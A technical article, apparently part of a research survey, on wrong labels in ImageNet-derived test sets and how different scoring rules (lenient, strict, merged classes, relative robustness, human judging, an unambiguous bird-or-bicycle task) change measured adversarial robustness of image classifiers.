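The judges did best on the screened validation images, where about half of the labels were wrong. On ImageNet-A, they found only one of the 14 labels that the annotator considered wrong, so their own estimate that 4.0% of 600 images in that set had wrong labels is of little use.

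In principle, the share of images that judges reject can be corrected for their known mistakes. If q is that share, t is the rate at which they reject wrong labels and u the rate at which they reject right ones, then

true error rate = (q − u) ÷ (t − u).

The correction works only if t and u were measured on similar images. For ImageNet-A, it gives between 0% and 3% when t and u come from the validation images, and 43%, with an interval from 16% to 70%, when they are based on the annotator's answers. In the second case t − u is only 0.06, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any error in the other figures.

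### Lower bounds from two models that agree

Volkov and colleagues estimated errors in test sets derived from ImageNet without any new annotation. They took the images on which GPT-5.4 and the zero-shot classifier SigLIP2-g gave the same answer. On ImageNet images from ImageNet-A's 200 classes, 2.57% of these shared answers were wrong by ReImageNet's labels. In ImageNet-A itself the models agreed on 3,541 images, and 14.80% of the shared answers differed from the label. If the models are jointly wrong just as often on both sets, the difference must come from wrong labels:

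(14.80% − 2.57%) × 3,541 ≈ 433 images.

| Test set | Images | Shared answers wrong on ImageNet | Shared answers that differ from this set's labels | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 4.74% | 11.15% | 436 (4.4%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 2.57% | 14.80% | 433 (5.8%) |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 30,000 | 2.97% | 4.99% | 456 (1.5%) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 4.74% | 13.38% | 2,861 (5.6%) |
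| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 5.30% | 8.96% | 436 (2.3%) |

Volkov and colleagues call these estimates lower bounds because the method counts no errors among images where the two models disagree. For ImageNet-V2, the estimate is well below the 11.9% that Guo found with human labels.

The bounds depend on the assumption that the two models share mistakes equally often on every set, which is least plausible for ImageNet-A. Its builders selected pictures that mislead classifiers, and they report that many do so through common associations, such as that of bird feeders with hummingbirds. Two models could easily make the same mistake on such a picture. If their shared error rate were twice as high on ImageNet-A as on ImageNet, the estimate would fall from 433 to about 342. If the rate were 14.8%, the calculation would give no evidence of wrong labels. The annotator's estimate of 10% is consistent with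 the published bound but doesn't confirm it, because the interval around that estimate begins at 5%.

### What changes with corrected answers

Guo rescored all 103 classifiers on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard. Under lenient scoring, which accepts ReImageNet's classes as well as the original answers, the best classifier's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. About half of its original errors were on images for which none of the original answers was correct.

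Lenient scoring can only raise a score, since it still gives a classifier credit for repeating a wrong label. Strict scoring accepts only the classes that annotators found in the picture. On the 4,767 images that show at least one ImageNet class, strict scoring raised the same classifier's score from 64.3% to 65.3%, and the interval for this 1.0-point gain includes zero. The classifier gained credit for 26% of its original errors and lost it for 13% of its original successes, but it had more successes than errors, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. Most of the 8.0-point gain therefore depends on still accepting answers that the annotators had rejected.

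The rankings changed little. Guo compared them with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Under strict scoring, τ was 0.93, and no classifier in the top ten moved by more than two places.

Correcting the answers did reverse one comparison between supervised and zero-shot classifiers. Effective robustness measures whether a classifier does better on a hard test than expected from its ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Guo fitted a line relating the two scores for the supervised classifiers, then measured how far the 22 zero-shot classifiers were above or below it. On ImageNet-Hard as a whole, the zero-shot classifiers were on average 3.7 points below the line with the original answers and 2.1 points above it with the corrected ones.

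That reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. The AI judges made the corrections outside the ImageNet half, and a zero-shot classifier had helped propose the classes they could choose from. On the ImageNet half, which people had relabelled, the zero-shot classifiers were still 8.4 points below the line, compared with 12.5 before. The calculation also kept the original labels for ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Correcting those labels helps zero-shot classifiers more than supervised ones, so it would raise the accuracy that the line predicts for them and probably reduce their apparent advantage.

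### Correctly labelled images that stay hard

Selecting images that models get wrong does find some that are hard to classify, not just mislabeled. Guo tested the 36 classifiers from the other two groups on the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 supervised classifiers got wrong. Their average accuracy was 22%, and 48% of their errors were on images with wrong labels.

He then kept only the images for which ReaL and ReImageNet both gave the original label and no other. This left 444 images, on which the same classifiers averaged 44%, twice their score on the unverified images but far below their 79% on the full validation set. On ImageNet-V2, accuracy similarly rose from 23% on the unverified images to 45% on the 265 verified ones, compared with 72% on the whole set.

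The verification is strict, and many of the images it removed had correct labels but showed several objects or were ones the two groups of annotators disagreed on. Few images remain when the screen is also strict. Of the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, only 41 passed verification, and the other classifiers averaged 25% accuracy on those 41. Building a large set of verified hard images therefore requires a much larger starting collection or a less strict screen.

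## Ways of scoring that allow for mismatched labels

Researchers have tried at least six ways to keep doubtful labels from determining a classifier's score. Some count more answers as correct, while others discard the stored label or avoid ambiguous images. Each method removes some mismatches but introduces an error of its own.

### Accepting any label in a relabelled set

Under this rule, any label that annotators found acceptable counts as correct, as do its equivalents, and an attack succeeds only if it changes the classifier's answer to a label outside that set. The rule handles wrong labels, pictures with several right labels and classes that the annotators have redefined, as long as the annotators' judgments are correct.

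Accepting any of an image's labels introduces a new error, because a classifier gets full credit for naming a minor object. Volkov and colleagues measured the effect on the 16,666 validation images with several labels. EVA-02 named an acceptable class on 91.1% of them but the largest object on only 58.8%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 77.2% and 51.2%. So on about a third of these images, EVA-02's answer counts as correct only because the rule accepts something other than the largest object.

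Many of those answers are reasonable, since the largest object may be something nobody would mention, such as a doormat. The ReImageNet annotators marked objects as "dominant" if a person would notice them immediately, whatever their size. On 668 images scored against the dominant object, the multimodal model Gemma 4 reached 79.3%, EVA-02 76.7% and EfficientNetV2 70.8%. When any label is accepted, EVA-02 leads Gemma 4 by more than 15 points on images with several labels. The sample is too small to establish that Gemma 4 is better at naming the main object, but it shows that EVA-02's large lead depends on the scoring rule.

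Volkov and colleagues warn that scores under the lenient rule are not directly comparable with single-label scores from the past decade. Researchers can rescore a classifier's saved predictions on unaltered images, but they have to rerun adversarial attacks. The labels are still changing because the annotators are rechecking them and the team invites corrections from the public. Published scores should therefore include the label version.

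### Merging equivalent classes

Merging classes removes a narrower kind of mismatch, in which two class names mean the same thing, but it risks combining classes that differ. Besides merging "notebook" into "laptop", Kertész merged "green lizard" into "chameleon" and "beaker" into "measuring cup", although the classes in each of these two pairs are different. He also merged "tiger cat" into "tabby", so any tigers in that class that his automatic clean-up missed would be labelled as tabbies.

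Merging can also join classes that are not equivalent. Kertész merges both "African elephant" and "Indian elephant" into "tusker", so confusing the two species no longer counts as an error. A list of equivalent pairs avoids this. If "tusker" is paired with each elephant separately, "African elephant" and "tusker" are both correct for a picture labelled "African elephant", but "Indian elephant" is still wrong.

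A lookup table can convert a classifier's old predictions to the merged classes, so comparison with older results is easy in principle. Correct predictions stay correct, so merging alone can't lower a classifier's accuracy. But researchers often make other changes at the same time. Kertész also changed 3,565 validation labels and removed 2,471 images, based on the predictions of ten models. The accuracy of one of the ten, a version of EfficientNet-B2, rose from 81.4% to 90.7%. The larger EfficientNet-B5, whose predictions were not used in the clean-up, rose only from 86.1% to 90.2% and fell behind. A classifier probably gains an advantage when its own predictions are used to choose the labels.

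### Coarse classes and distant targets

Elsayed and colleagues grouped ImageNet classes much more broadly, because most people cannot identify a Chesapeake Bay retriever. They combined some of the 1,000 classes into three pairs: dog and cat, spider and snake, and broccoli and cabbage. Each attack had to change a picture's classification to the other class in its pair, such as from cat to dog.

Using broad groups avoids disputes over breeds and synonyms. It does not help when a picture shows several objects, because a laptop and a desk would probably belong to different groups. It also does not remove differences in dataset composition. For example, Elsayed and colleagues excluded pet pictures with large green lawns because nearly all of them showed dogs, so the people in their experiment could have answered from the colour alone.

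Scoring by group hides real mistakes between classes in the same group. Calling a beagle a husky counts as correct, for example. This can change a score greatly, since adversarial attacks on dog pictures usually make the classifier predict another breed.

An evaluator can instead keep all 1,000 classes and require the attack to make the classifier choose a specific, unrelated class. Even a target chosen at random will rarely fit the picture. If three classes besides the original label fit, the chance of drawing one of them is 3 in 999, or 0.3%. But a targeted score misses errors that land on any other class. If the target is "broccoli" and the classifier changes its answer from "laptop" to "toaster", the attack counts as a failure even though the classifier is plainly wrong.

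Neither design gives numbers comparable with older untargeted results. An evaluator could convert the old predictions to coarse classes, but the original attack may have stopped at a neighbouring breed when it could have reached a different coarse class.

### Comparing the answer with the classifier's own

The relative robustness of Xie and colleagues replaces the stored label with the classifier's answer on the clean picture. In the earlier notation, pᵢ is the answer before the attack, qᵢ the answer afterwards and yᵢ the original label:

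relative robustness = #{i : qᵢ = pᵢ} ÷ #I

For the same altered pictures, this can be split into two parts:

relative robustness = robust accuracy + #{i : qᵢ = pᵢ and pᵢ ≠ yᵢ} ÷ #I

The second part is the share of pictures on which the classifier keeps an answer other than the original label. Some of those answers are acceptable and deserve credit, but others are wrong throughout. For example, a classifier that answers "broccoli" to every picture has a relative robustness of 100%. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is weaker than standard robustness because it includes incorrect predictions.

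Their results allow a rough estimate of this second part. Swin-B, one of the five classifiers they tested, has a robust accuracy of 54.4% on ImageNet under their attack, and they report relative robustness above 59% for the group. If both figures come from similar images, at least 4.6 percentage points of Swin-B's relative robustness come from images to which it never gave the original label.

The advantage is that the test needs no labels, so it can use far more pictures. Xie and colleagues started with about three million captioned web pictures. They removed placeholders for missing files and pictures without content, such as random icons. They then gave each remaining picture a score for how unusual its CLIP embedding was and kept the million closest to the median. The classifiers ranked differently on these pictures than on ImageNet:

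| Classifier | Robust accuracy on ImageNet | Relative robustness on web pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of two classifiers | 58.65% | 17.40% |
| Swin-L | 57.35% | 16.54% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 56.53% | 16.92% |
| ConvNeXt-L+CS | 55.94% | 18.00% |
| Swin-B | 54.41% | 16.64% |

The five classifiers are within 1.5 points of each other on the web pictures, so the new order means little.

Because many web pictures may show nothing from ImageNet's classes, Xie and colleagues also tested CLIP on picking each picture's own caption from a batch of 32. It succeeded on 73.7% of unaltered pictures, 21.2% after changes of up to 1/255 per pixel value, and 5.5% after changes of up to 3/255. This test gives each picture a correct answer, but it again counts only one label as correct when others may also fit. For example, if a batch contains two beach photographs, either caption may fit both.

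Calculating relative robustness for an older evaluation usually requires new attacks, because standard evaluations skip pictures that the classifier gets wrong at the start.

### Having people judge the final picture

People can judge the altered picture itself, which matters most when an attack makes large changes. If judges are asked whether the picture still shows a laptop, they can catch attacks that have replaced or ruined the object. But they need to see the classifier's new answer to recognise when it has only switched to another acceptable name for the same object.

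The attack can also mislead human judges. Elsayed and colleagues showed people attacked pictures for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns, and asked them to choose between two classes. The attacks influenced their choices, although the changes were so small that someone with unlimited time would still recognise the original class. As a control, the team added the attack pattern upside down to other pictures, to separate the attack's effect from a general loss of image quality. Crowd workers normally have much longer to look, but a test that rewards speed could lead them to accept some of the classifier's mistakes.

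Human judgement also takes a lot of work, because every new attack produces new pictures for people to judge. Older results can be rescored only if the researchers kept the altered images, and studies that gave their judges different instructions may not be comparable.

### Building a task without ambiguity

Brown and colleagues proposed a contest with only two classes, bird and bicycle, instead of ImageNet's classes. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* invited researchers to take part as attackers or defenders.

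At least three people had to judge each picture. A picture of a bird qualified only if all of them answered "definitely yes" to the bird and "definitely no" to the bicycle. Judges were meant to choose these answers only if they were confident that no other judge would disagree. The object also had to be real, completely visible and fill at least half the picture, so toys and paintings did not qualify.

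Attackers would have full access to each classifier and could submit any picture, including an entirely new one. The classifier could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". An attack succeeded only if

- every judge agreed that the picture unambiguously showed one class, and
- the classifier confidently gave the other class.

A classifier could always abstain on an attacked picture without penalty. To stop classifiers from abstaining on everything, the rules required perfect accuracy on 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. The first classifier to survive 90 days of attacks would win half the prize money. Defenders could appeal to a review board if they thought a picture was ambiguous.

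This design removes all three kinds of label mismatch, but only by covering very little. It excludes small, partly hidden and unusual objects, which a classifier in ordinary use has to handle. Because a classifier is allowed to abstain, it could also win by abstaining on every odd picture. Since the task is new, its scores cannot be compared with ImageNet results.

#### What became of the contest

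The organisers began with a warm-up that used three fixed attacks. The table shows accuracy when each classifier could abstain on 20% of the pictures. Brown and colleagues list these entries among others:

| Classifier | Clean pictures | Rotated and shifted | Small pixel changes (SPSA) | Small pixel changes (Boundary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet trained on ImageNet | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
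| TRADESv2, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first row is strong evidence that attacks cause real mistakes. The people who labelled the pictures had agreed unanimously, and nobody would accept "bicycle" as a label for a bird, so doubtful labels cannot explain the fall from 100% to 1.6%.

The perfect score in the last row is weak evidence of a better classifier. Brown and colleagues had shown that a trivial defence, which added random noise to the picture and rounded the classifier's output to 0 or 1, could stop both pixel attacks without making the classifier any better at recognising birds. The warm-up was only meant to prepare for the full contest, in which attackers could adapt to each defence.

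That contest apparently never opened. In April 2020 the organisers were still checking the winning entry and preparing the launch, according to a copy of the project page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The code that Brown and colleagues published was last changed in September 2020, according to a listing updated in December 2025.

People need to check altered pictures even when the originals are clear. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) examined attacks on a bird-or-bicycle classifier trained with TRADES, a method for making classifiers more robust. The classifier still recognised the bicycles, but the attacked pictures of them had obvious features of birds, and the attacked pictures of birds had features of bicycles. Under the contest's rules, judges might have rejected some of these pictures as ambiguous.

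### One laptop under all six designs

Suppose a picture shows a portable computer and nothing else from ImageNet's classes. Its original label is "laptop", and an attack changes the classifier's answer from "laptop" to "notebook". Standard scoring counts this as a success for the attack.

| Design | Attack success? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any acceptable label | No | "notebook" is acceptable, provided that the annotators or the list of equivalents included it |
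| Merged classes | No | both answers are now the same class |
| Coarse classes or distant target | No | both answers are computers, and neither is a distant target such as "broccoli" |
| Classifier's own clean answer | Yes | the answer changed |
| Human judges | Depends on the question | yes if they only confirm that it is still a laptop; no if they judge whether "notebook" fits |
| Task without ambiguity | Does not arise | the two classes overlap, so the task would not include both |

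Relative robustness is the only design in the table that always counts the change as a success. It is therefore useful for measuring how stable a classifier's answers are, but not for counting its mistakes.

### Reporting strict and lenient scores together

The main objection to lenient rules is that they hide real errors. A classifier may miss the main object and get credit for naming something in the background, or confuse two species without penalty because someone has merged their labels. If an attack makes a classifier overlook a person holding a laptop and name the curtains behind them, a rule that accepts any visible object still counts the classifier as robust.

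Evaluators can answer this objection by also reporting a strict score. Guo did this for ImageNet-Hard, and most of the best classifier's gain under the lenient rule disappeared under the strict one. A reader who saw only the lenient score would greatly overestimate the effect of correcting the labels.

Robust accuracy is easier to report under both strict and lenient scoring rules than attack success rate. If the lenient rule accepts every answer that the strict rule accepts, robust accuracy can't be lower under the lenient rule on the same altered pictures. The success rate can move either way because its denominator, the number of initially right answers, also changes. Suppose a classifier starts with 50 right answers out of 100 under a strict rule, and an attack makes 25 of them wrong. The success rate is 50% and robust accuracy is 25%. If a lenient rule accepts all 100 initial answers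 and the attack makes 65 of them wrong, the success rate rises to 65% even though robust accuracy also rises, to 35%.

The true figure may not lie between the two scores, since both may depend on the same annotators. If those annotators missed an object or misidentified a species, the mistake will affect both scores.

Several releases from 2025 and 2026 use parts of these designs. In ReImageNet, Volkov and colleagues accept any of an image's labels and also offer crops with a single labelled object for stricter scoring. In March 2026, Kisel and colleagues took the same approach to equivalent classes, using 625 classes in which about 40% of the images have several labels. Among benchmarks for adversarial attacks, Fazlija and colleagues' SCOOTER (2025) selected pictures with only one ImageNet object, while RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard still uses the original labels.

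These are choices by individual teams, not a common reporting standard. Guo recommends that developers publish accuracy on corrected labels alongside accuracy on the original labels, and that the maintainers of hard test sets release corrected answers. He plans to release a script that rebuilds such answers for 5,464 ImageNet-Hard images from ReImageNet's annotations.
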